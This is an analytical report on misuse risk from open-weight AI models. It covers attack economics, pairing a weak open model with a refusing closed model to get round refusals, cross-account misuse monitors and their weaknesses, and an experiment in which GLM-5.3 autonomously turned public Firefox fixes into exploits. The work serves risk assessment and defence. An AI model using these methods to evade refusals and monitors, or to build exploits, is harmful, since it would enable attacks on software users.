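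Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that in roughly 18 months one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 trailed comparable closed models by four to seven months on AISI's tests. If Osman is right, home users would get that level of performance about two years after closed models first reached it, a much longer lag than Epoch estimates.

### Are prices still falling?

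Researchers agree that the price of a given level of performance has fallen, but disagree about how fast. Epoch AI found that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These figures overstate the savings on a whole task if newer models write more tokens to reach the same score.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running entire benchmarks. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models with the best combination of price and performance. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

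Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. After adjusting for the models' capability, Zhu estimates that list prices per token fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). The whole decline came in 2025, with no clear change in the first seven months of 2026.

Part of the difference comes from what each study measures. Gundlach and colleagues follow the best-value models, while Zhu's index covers all models on sale with benchmark scores. But even the lowest price per token among Zhu's more capable models fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the capability required. The studies also cover different periods, and Gundlach and colleagues' data end before the months of 2026 when prices were flat.

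Zhu's data can't show how the price of a completed task has changed. The first version of the paper, from August, reported a result on this, but Zhu withdrew it in November. The token counts behind it came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they could not show changes over time. The revised estimates are consistent with either a rise or a fall. Zhu also cites an Epoch study by Emberson and Roodman, which found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell 13-fold per year. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on that study's cost frontier, too few to test the claim.

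Home users benefit from better models but not from cheaper hosting. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold improvement per year to better algorithms, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. If that applies to small models, someone who already owns a graphics card can do the same work each year with a third of the computation needed the year before. Someone buying an RTX 5090 now pays about five times its launch price, which would offset more than a year of that improvement.

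### When does compute limit a misuser?

Compute limits what someone misusing a model can do when successes are rare, an automatic check can recognise them, and failed attempts have no consequence beyond the compute they use. Searching for a flaw in a private copy of a program can meet these conditions. An RTX 5090 producing 400 tokens a second can make about 6,900 attempts a day at 5,000 tokens each, using less than $3 of electricity. If one attempt in a thousand works, that is about seven successes a day.

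Harder tasks can cost far more. Epoch researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. A person could afford one such attack, but perhaps not hundreds.

Running a weak model many times is less useful against a live system, where failures can attract attention, and the model's low price doesn't reduce that risk. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working and a 1% chance of exposing the attacker. The attacker then has about a one in three chance of being exposed before the first success. With a stronger model that works 40% of the time and has the same 1% risk per attempt, the chance of being exposed first is about 2%.

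Skill has often been a bigger obstacle than compute. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a shortage of expertise used to be the main bottleneck in building attacks on recently fixed flaws, and frontier models have largely removed it. Attackers still need time and resources to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. When a harmful project needs physical materials and laboratory work, each failed attempt may take weeks, so cheap tokens save little overall.

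The three kinds of misuser below have different limits. The hardware is an example, and the token counts assume a small dense model running in batches of eight.

| Misuser | Example hardware | Tokens per day | Likely main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone user | one RTX 5090 | 35 million | skill and checking |
| Criminal group | 20 such cards | 700 million | exposure and skilled staff |
| State | a large data centre | many billions | access to well-defended targets |

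Lone users gain the most from a cheap model that supplies skills they lack, but they are also the least able to tell whether its answers are right. The blogger jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3-flash day and night to attack systems on the internet, with hardly any human involvement. The cost calculations support the claim that people can afford to run the model more than the claim that it can carry out attacks largely on its own, because cheap tokens don't guarantee that an attack works or goes unnoticed.

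A criminal group can buy more attempts, but with diminishing returns. If the share of problems left unsolved is proportional to the number of samples raised to the power of −0.3, as in the earlier example, twenty times as many samples would cut that share by about 60%. The group can also spread the cost of a specialist over many crimes. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that cheap open models are making it easier for criminals to automate and personalise their attacks. In personalised fraud, a victim's reply shows that a message has worked, so the fraud can be profitable even if few messages succeed.

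A state has little need to save money by using a small model, since it can run the largest open-weight models or train its own. It can also employ specialists to check the results, and it has less to fear from the police. The low cost therefore matters most to people and groups that could not otherwise pay for the computing or the expertise.

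## Can misusers combine a weak open model with a stronger closed one?

A misuser can combine a small open model with a stronger closed one, which refuses openly harmful requests but helps with ordinary technical work. On one set of harmful programming tasks, a small open model succeeded about 24% of the time alone and 50% when paired with a closed model that scored zero alone. The tests are artificial, and pairing adds little once the open model can do all the work.

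### Why two safe models may not be safe together

Developers usually test models for misuse one at a time. An open model may pass because it is too weak to complete a harmful project, and a closed model because it refuses to help. But a project may include some parts that are hard but look harmless, which the open model can't do, and others that are easy but openly harmful, which the closed model refuses to do.

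Suppose a project succeeds only if some available model completes every part. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the chances that the open model completes each part, and b₁, b₂ and so on the chances for the closed model, counting a refusal as a failure. If the parts are independent, a person who gives each part to the better model succeeds with probability

max(a₁, b₁) × max(a₂, b₂) × …

| Models available | Hard, harmless-looking part | Easy, openly harmful part | Whole project |
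|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 5% | 95% | 4.8% |
| Closed model | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Both | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |

The two separate scores, 4.8% and 0.9%, do not determine the joint score. If the closed model instead completed the hard part 1% of the time and the easy part 90% of the time, its score would still be 0.9%, but adding it to the open model would not help.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows theoretically that agents that are provably safe on their own can still behave unsafely as a group. Testing agents separately therefore can't guarantee in general that they are safe together, but this result doesn't measure how often real combinations are dangerous.

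### What Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested such combinations with three closed Claude 3 models and five open models. In their main experiment, each of the 300 tasks was to write a working program with a specified security flaw, which an attacker might try to slip into open-source software. GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest closed model tested, scored zero on its own.

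| Open model | Best score alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The researchers also had each model do every part of the task itself, to check whether the gain came only from dividing the work. Working this way helped the open models little or made them perform worse, so most of the gain came from the second model.

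Llama 2 70B gained the most, but it is too big to count as a small model here. Of the three small models, Mistral 7B doubled its score, while the two Llama models still scored poorly.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5% when paired with Opus, but Mistral 7B never exceeded 6.2% with any closed model. A pair of image models produced acceptable explicit images 14% to 54% of the time, depending on the subject, while neither exceeded 12% alone. Pairing also helped with manipulative tweets, but the readers in that test were simulated.

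A language model wrote the programming tasks and another graded them, so some solutions counted as successes may not work in practice. Grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, though. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a closed model that never produces a harmful output can enable misuse. They recommend that developers test combinations of models and repeat the tests after release, because each new model creates new combinations. They published a peer-reviewed version in 2025.

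### Tests with newer models, and real cases

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that closed models tended to refuse and weak open models usually got wrong. The open model in each pair was Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the result after the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B further on harmless examples and sent more requests to the closed model.

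| Closed model | Asked directly | Paired | Paired, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

Comparing the pair with GPT-5 alone overstates the benefit of pairing, because GPT-5's refusals count as wrong answers. It is fairer to compare the pair with the open model alone, which scored close to random guessing. If each question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and GPT-5 added about 20 to 26 points.

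Pairing raised scores most with the closed models that refused most often. But the pairs with GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored much lower than the pair with Gemini, so refusals remained useful. The questions were unusual, since only about 1% of the 4,800 candidates met all the researchers' conditions.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on difficult hacking exercises. The model solved none in an ordinary scaffold and 36.7% to 40.0% when it directed copies of GPT-5.2 in a different scaffold. The change of scaffold may account for part of the gain, and GPT-5.2 probably supplied most of the technical ability. The open model is also not small.

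Misusers already use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly sees this among the people it bans. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation they wanted to run on a DeepSeek model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model. None of these reports measures how much the second model helped.

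### When does combining fail or become unnecessary?

Some projects include work that is both hard and openly harmful. If the project in the first table had a third part like this, the open model might complete it 5% of the time and the closed model 1%. The chance of success with both models would then fall from 85.5% to 4.3%. Dividing a task can also lose information. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that dividing the work gave worse results than asking the closed model directly on harmless questions it was willing to answer.

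Putting the parts together also takes skill. If only 30% of the assembled results in the example worked, the chance of success would fall from 85.5% to about 26%. Scaffolds that split a task into steps can do some of this work, as in the tests with gpt-oss-120b, where the open model coordinated the others itself. But a program can check the answer to a hacking exercise, while a lone user with a real project may not notice that one part is wrong.

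A strong enough open model makes the combination unnecessary. If the open model in the first table completed the hard part 85% of the time instead of 5%, it would finish the project alone 81% of the time, and adding the closed model would raise that by less than five percentage points. Some open models may already be this close to closed ones in certain fields. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

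The 50 biology questions also support this objection. The researchers kept only questions on which three strong models agreed and treated the agreed answer as correct. One of the three was the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, so anyone who could run it could answer these questions without a closed model.

When an open model alone can do what previously took two models, pairing becomes less important as a separate danger, but misuse does not become less likely. Pairing matters most for people limited to a small model and for long cyberattacks, where even leading open models have trailed closed ones by about seven months.

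### Testing a new open model together with closed ones

Before releasing an open model, a developer can test it both alone and paired with a stronger closed model. The open model's marginal risk on a set of harmful tasks is then the best success rate with it, alone or paired, minus the best rate people could already reach without it.

Taking other available models into account can lower an estimate of what a release adds, as well as raise it. On the programming tasks, Llama 2 70B improved by about 39 points when paired with Claude 3 Opus. But if Mistral 7B were already available, people could reach 49.7% with it, and releasing Llama 2 70B would not raise the best success rate.

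In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses and found that it still performed worse on average than the company's closed o3 model. A joint assessment would also measure what the two models could do together.

Ten closed models and 20 open ones make 200 pairs to test, and each new closed model adds 20 more. Testing only the largest models would save work but could miss the most dangerous pair, since Mistral 7B did better with Claude 3 Opus than the much larger Mixtral did. Testing also means that legitimate users get a new model later, or not at all if the developer decides that a pair is too dangerous. They might then lose a useful model partly because of what another company's model can do.

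It is also unclear what score should stop a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody has set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. A joint test can also become outdated when a stronger closed model appears after the release.

The closed model's provider can still change its model, so it has good reason to run its own tests of the two models together. But its main remedy is to refuse more requests that look harmless. GPT-5 already declined about half of the partial requests in the biology tests, and scientists with legitimate reasons to ask similar questions would probably get refusals too.

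### Monitoring across requests

A closed model's provider can look for suspicious patterns in users' requests, but it sees only the part of a misuser's project that goes through its service.

Monitors can be good at detecting misuse within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested them on conversations that spread a harmful goal over several requests. The better monitors reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning that they gave a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher suspicion score than a harmless one 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm after the harmful work had begun and before it was complete, when an alarm could still prevent the harm without interrupting a conversation that was still harmless.

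A monitor has more evidence when it reviews all of an account's conversations together. In the biology study, this raised the AUC of a 70-billion-parameter monitor from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised a smaller monitor's only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both monitors produced many more false alarms when attackers adapted to them. The method also assumes that each person uses only one account. Identity checks could make this more likely, but legitimate users would lose some privacy, and people without suitable documents might lose access.

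Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that links related activity across accounts. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to one, it detected 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false alarm rate detected 55%. The new monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

A false-alarm rate of 1.47% would disrupt 14,700 conversations a day on a service with a million legitimate ones. The researchers also counted standard hacking exercises as misuse in their test. A provider that did the same would block students who use these exercises to learn about security. The monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

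### Sharing information between providers

If a misuser spreads a project across several companies' services, each company may see too little to recognise it. Sharing information between companies can help. OpenAI confirmed that a group it had banned was the same one Anthropic had described in a report, according to Axios.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among its proposals for the field. Some companies have committed to sharing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's promise to share threat patterns through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

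A permanent centre for this purpose could also include governments. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for one, but *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that the plan covers critical industries that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop the leading models. The paper recommends a centre that includes developers and data-centre operators.

Sharing records can harm users who have done nothing wrong. A false alarm at one company could lead others to block the same person, who might struggle to find out why or to appeal. Companies also have to remove private information before they share records. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of how organisations share information about cyberattacks, 14 of 18 practitioners chose this as a task where AI could help, but the same number doubted that AI would handle sharing tasks correctly.

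Even when companies cooperate well, they can learn little about an open model running at home by sharing records. If a misuser pairs such a model with a single closed one, the closed model's provider already has all the records that any company could share.

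## Does risk depend more on the weights or on what users add?

There is no general answer, because better weights and good tools make each other more useful. But in cyberattacks, the sharpest recent rise in what open models can do came with new weights. Users' additions matter most for harmful tasks of fixed difficulty, since each better model needs less help to complete them.

The argument for worrying about additions can be set out in four steps:

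1. After a release, users can add inference compute, tools and fine-tuning.
2. These additions raise dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones.
3. The developer can neither observe the additions nor withdraw the weights.
4. A test of the weights alone therefore understates the risk.

Users can clearly add compute and tools. How much this raises dangerous capabilities depends partly on how quickly an attacker can check each attempt, and a software exploit is much easier to check than a toxin.

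Developers can't see or control how people use private copies of an open model. The UK AI Security Institute calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. This is less true of the largest open models, because most people have to pay a hosting company to run them, and the host could look for misuse. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one of these models. When Z.ai announced it in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai lost that control when it published the weights.

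Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which published the work, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Closed models are vulnerable too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model, unlike that of an open one, can correct it afterwards.

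The conclusion follows only if the developer's test used weaker additions than users will have. A developer that tests with fine-tuning, good tools and a lot of compute could overestimate what a home user can do. Greater capability also does not raise marginal risk if people could already cause the same harm with another model.

### Why testing before release may miss more

Goemans and colleagues use "model-level governance" for measures based on what a model can do, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of the weights and training to refuse harmful requests. This approach works less well if developers fail to draw out a model's abilities, if they cannot reduce the dangers they find, or if missing a danger would do more harm. They concentrate on the first problem and argue that extra inference compute and better systems make it worse.

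Inference compute can narrow the gap between leading models and weaker ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This matters because model-level governance depends largely on closed models keeping a lead over open ones, whose safeguards are harder to maintain. Someone who can get the same help from an open model doesn't need to defeat a closed model's safeguards.

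Systems built around models are harder to predict. Google DeepMind built an agent called Big Sleep by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw, and outside teams have since built systems for the same work. A complex scaffold takes skill and compute to develop, but once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues expect complex scaffolds to add more as the models inside them improve, which would give developers more combinations to anticipate.

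They propose supplementing tests of the model with other forms of governance. The right-hand column shows how far each form could apply to someone who runs an open model privately.

| Approach | What it involves | Use against private misuse of an open model |
|---|---|---|
| System governance | Companies test products that make a model much more capable | Little if the user writes the scaffold |
| Entity governance | Rules for how AI companies manage risk internally | Weak once the weights are public |
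| Agent governance | Limits on what agents may do, and ways to identify them | Only where other services enforce it |
| Cloud governance | Identity checks and monitoring by companies that rent out computing | None on a home computer |
| Societal resilience | Defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | Works whichever model the attacker uses |

Cloud providers could monitor for harmful content or for unusual computing patterns. Goemans and colleagues doubt that content monitoring on the required scale would be legal or commercially practical, and identity checks may conflict with privacy rules. Monitoring computing patterns would work only if misuse needs enough compute to stand out from ordinary customers' work.

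### Does the base model still set the limit?

One objection is that users' additions change little because the base model limits their effect. Big Sleep and many other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things, even if the most capable systems still rely on frontier models. They want to supplement model-level governance, not replace it.

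This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks only frontier models matter. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, attributes a similar argument to the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. On his reading, they no longer think AI's offensive capabilities can be limited to well-meaning users.

But the reply does not show that users' additions are the reason weaker models have become more dangerous. Better weights also raise the capability that everyone can reach. In UK AISI's cyber tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months, while newer open models trailed by 4 to 7 months. UK AISI had not tuned its scaffold or settings for the newer open models, so such tuning cannot explain the narrower gap.

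GLM-5.3 is a clearer case. In July 2026, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Claude Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working exploits. GLM-5.3 came out the next month. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, it took full control of the program in 4%, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 never did. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, still puts it six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

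Dennison also said that results in Semgrep's own tests differed more between a bare prompt and a decent scaffold than between models. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini kept their company's scaffold fixed and scored eight models against 15 flaws that developers had already fixed in a web application. Open models still trailed the best closed ones, by what the three call a narrow gap. Both companies sell security tools, and both tests mainly measure finding flaws, which is easier for open models than exploiting them.

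Such tests cannot divide a system's success into a share for the weights and a share for the scaffold. Suppose a weak model succeeds 1% of the time alone and 5% with a good scaffold, while a strong model succeeds 10% and 50% of the time. The scaffold multiplies both models' success rates by five, and the stronger weights multiply the rate by ten with or without the scaffold. Neither alone accounts for the 50%. If the weights give a success rate of zero, as Pythia's did on programming problems, a scaffold that multiplies the rate leaves it at zero.

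### Who can pay for the best performance?

Ord draws a nearly opposite conclusion about open models from the growing importance of inference compute. His February 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a future in which training compute stays at about the level used for GPT-4 or grows only slowly, and most improvement comes from using more compute on each task. Downloading the weights would then save users little, because they would still have to pay for inference, the larger expense. Open models would become much less valuable to them and also less dangerous.

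By October, Ord (2025) expected only a "somewhat" smaller role for open weights in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He also made an exception for people who need high performance on just a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. They can use a lot of compute on each task, so more models become good enough for their purpose.

The February essay offers a rule of thumb that shows how both arguments can be right. Measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, it is

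effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute.

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times its usual inference compute gains the equivalent of 2.8 orders of magnitude in training compute, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations and run normally. The table shows the rule applied to an older and a newer open model, assuming that some harmful task becomes possible at the level of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

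| Training compute | Level with 100 times the inference | Level with 10,000 times | Extra inference needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (older model) | 10²⁵·⁴ | 10²⁶·⁸ | about 720 times |
| 10²⁵ (newer model) | 10²⁶·⁴ | 10²⁷·⁸ | about 27 times |

Ord's argument is about the best performance anyone can get. A user who can pay for 10,000 times the inference stays 1.4 orders of magnitude ahead of one who can pay for 100 times, whichever model they use, so publishing the weights does not close the gap. Goemans and colleagues focus on what users can do below the frontier. The newer model lets the poorer user do the harmful task, even though the richer user remains ahead.

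The rule is rough, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* warns against relying on it too much. Many methods stop helping after a certain amount of extra compute, although developers have been raising that amount. If the gains in the example stopped at 100 times the compute, nobody could do the harmful task with the older model at any price. The weights would then set a hard limit, and small models are the most likely to reach it.

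Hardware requirements give Ord's argument some support. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report in which the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 processors. Few people who download such a model can run it themselves, but they can rent access by the token. Training can also move some of the cost back to the developer. Z.ai paid once for GLM-5.3's practice during training, and users get the resulting skill without paying for that practice again.

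### From a public fix to a working attack

Epoch AI's work on the "patch gap" shows how cheaply someone who rents a large open model can get a dangerous result. The patch gap is the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships the new version, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. An attacker who recognises a security fix can work out the flaw it corrects and attack people who still have the old version.

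Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could build such exploits on its own. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they gave it the current Firefox version, a few simple tools and all the information public by the release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not reached the stable release, and let it choose the flaws and the method of attack. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

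GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest success took 12 hours. In one attempt, it used an upcoming fix for a memory bug to find a way to read and change the browser's memory. Firefox's other protections still blocked the file, so the model added more stages, working out what caused crashes and abandoning methods that failed. Every attack on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so repeating the attack should now be harder.

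Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, but the whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment, cost more than $100,000. The first attacker might have to pay for some of this preparation, but later ones could copy the method. The same team spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none worked. A target's defences can therefore matter as much as the attacker's model, although better prompts or a stronger model might have succeeded.

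The experiment did not compare different scaffolds or models, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Because the tools were simple, most of the skill was probably in GLM-5.3's weights, and the user mainly had to add many hours of inference. No hosting company, including Z.ai, refused or interrupted the work, though the researchers had described it as a security exercise. A $1,000 run is also unlikely to look unusual to a cloud company, so this kind of misuse may be hard to detect from computing patterns.

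None of this shows that a small model could do the same. The closest evidence concerns GLM-5.3-Flash, which is smaller than GLM-5.3 but not necessarily small enough for a home computer. Kumari reports that Anthropic gave it public information about two known flaws, one in Chrome, and that the model combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time, $20.40 of compute and 20 minutes of human attention. It had much more help than the model in Epoch's experiment, because it did not have to find the flaws.

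### Acceleration or catastrophe?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued against the fear that an open model as capable as Claude Mythos would cause a disaster. In his April post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he conceded that the cyber risk was less hypothetical than earlier worries about open models. A reader's comment on Interconnects quotes him as saying that modern models are complex systems that need tools and infrastructure as well as weights. On this view, publishing the weights is less worrying because the system also depends on what users add.

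In early autumn, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Lambert saw little evidence that much had changed. He argued that even an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have looked more like existing problems speeding up than a step change, and that the world would have been more or less fine. A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, known as "Black October", followed.

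On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. But he noted that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack. To use the exploit Epoch built, for example, an attacker would still have to get Firefox users to visit the malicious page.

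The October disclosures are weak evidence for either side. A disclosure shows that someone found and reported a flaw, often so that the developer could fix it, but not that anyone used it in an attack. A rise in disclosures also does not show how often people used open models to find the flaws. Security teams were under strain, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system was working. Neither side has said how much additional harm would count as a step change, so each can claim that the same events fit its prediction.

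Crime records also give an unclear answer. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI in September 2026, reports that most documented criminal use had involved closed models. For example, a scam network in Cambodia used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud until OpenAI disrupted it. This is some evidence that criminals had not yet moved to open models in large numbers. But OpenAI could investigate the network because it ran the service. A criminal with a private copy of an open model leaves no such records with a provider, so the documented cases probably understate the share of open models by an unknown amount.

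### What defenders gain

The same weights and tools also help people defend software. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Pedhapati and colleagues want open models as a backup because closed ones sometimes refuse legitimate security work, or do it badly without any warning. A defender who runs an open model also keeps sensitive code private and does not depend on a company that might change or withdraw its service.

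Limited access to a closed model can also help defenders by giving them a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That work also produces fixes, but Epoch's experiment shows that attackers can learn from a fix once it is public.

Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall. They recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and releasing updates faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 built each of its attacks in less than two days.

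## How can a developer estimate what users will later get from a model?

A developer can work out who might misuse a model, give testers the resources those people would have, and estimate what larger budgets and later inventions would add. Testers can measure fairly directly what a user gets from a few tries with today's tools. Ruling out rare successes can take far more tries than the user would make, so the developer has to forecast part of the answer.

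### Giving testers what users will have

Goemans and colleagues suggest basing the tests on threat modelling, which means working out who would attempt a harm and with what resources. A lone user might have one graphics card for a month, enough to generate about a billion tokens at the speeds given earlier. If the developer underestimates the user's resources, every later test will be too weak, and the developer won't be able to tell from the results. The developer may first notice the mistake when hobbyists publish results that took more computing than the tests assumed an attacker would have.

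Testers then run the model at several levels of inference compute, for example with 1, 10 and 100 samples and with short and long reasoning. A single level can't show whether more compute would help. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, or many runs stop because they run out of tokens, the test hasn't reached the model's limit.

A scaffold can hide as much of a model's ability as a small inference budget can. A developer that tests a model only in its own scaffold may get a low score for reasons that have little to do with the task. The 4.7-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 0.150 in one public scaffold and 0.968 in another. Developers can usually spot this problem by checking the run logs for formatting errors, repeated commands or work that the model abandoned early. Testers should also choose among a model's answers using the checks a user would have, which are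 usually better for software exploits than for biological protocols.

Finally, testers fine-tune the model as a user could, to stop it refusing and to improve its skill at the harmful task. Without this step, a refusal can look like a lack of ability. On one set of written biology questions, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but a fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and a drop in its scores on ordinary benchmarks suggests that it has.

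### What ten failures can show

Suppose a model fails a harmful task in all ten tries. If its true success rate were above 26%, ten failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The test therefore rules out rates above 26% with 95% confidence, but nothing lower. In general, n failures leave open any success rate up to

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The last column of the table shows what this would mean for a user who can make 1,000 tries and has a reliable check.

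| Tries, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | User's chance of at least one success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would fail all ten tries 95% of the time. The user with 1,000 tries would still succeed at least once about 99% of the time, by the coverage formula given earlier.

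To keep that user's chance of success below 5%, the success rate per try has to be under about 0.005%. To show this directly, a developer would have to see about 60,000 tries fail without a success. The developer needs about 58 times as many tries as the user, whatever the user's budget is.

This is feasible for short tasks. At 5,000 tokens each, 60,000 tries take 300 million tokens, or about nine days on one RTX 5090. But a single run of AISI's simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so 60,000 runs would cost about $2.8 million for one task and one scaffold. The result would not apply to a better scaffold, because a model that fails 60,000 times with poor tools may succeed quickly with good ones.

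### Forecasting from partial progress

Developers can avoid most of this cost by measuring the model's success rate at each stage of a task. Suppose a task has four stages, and testers start 50 runs at the beginning of each stage, supplying correct results for the earlier ones. If ten of the 50 runs succeed at each stage, the estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Ten full runs would almost certainly have produced no success, but from the 200 partial runs developers can estimate that a user with 1,000 tries would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

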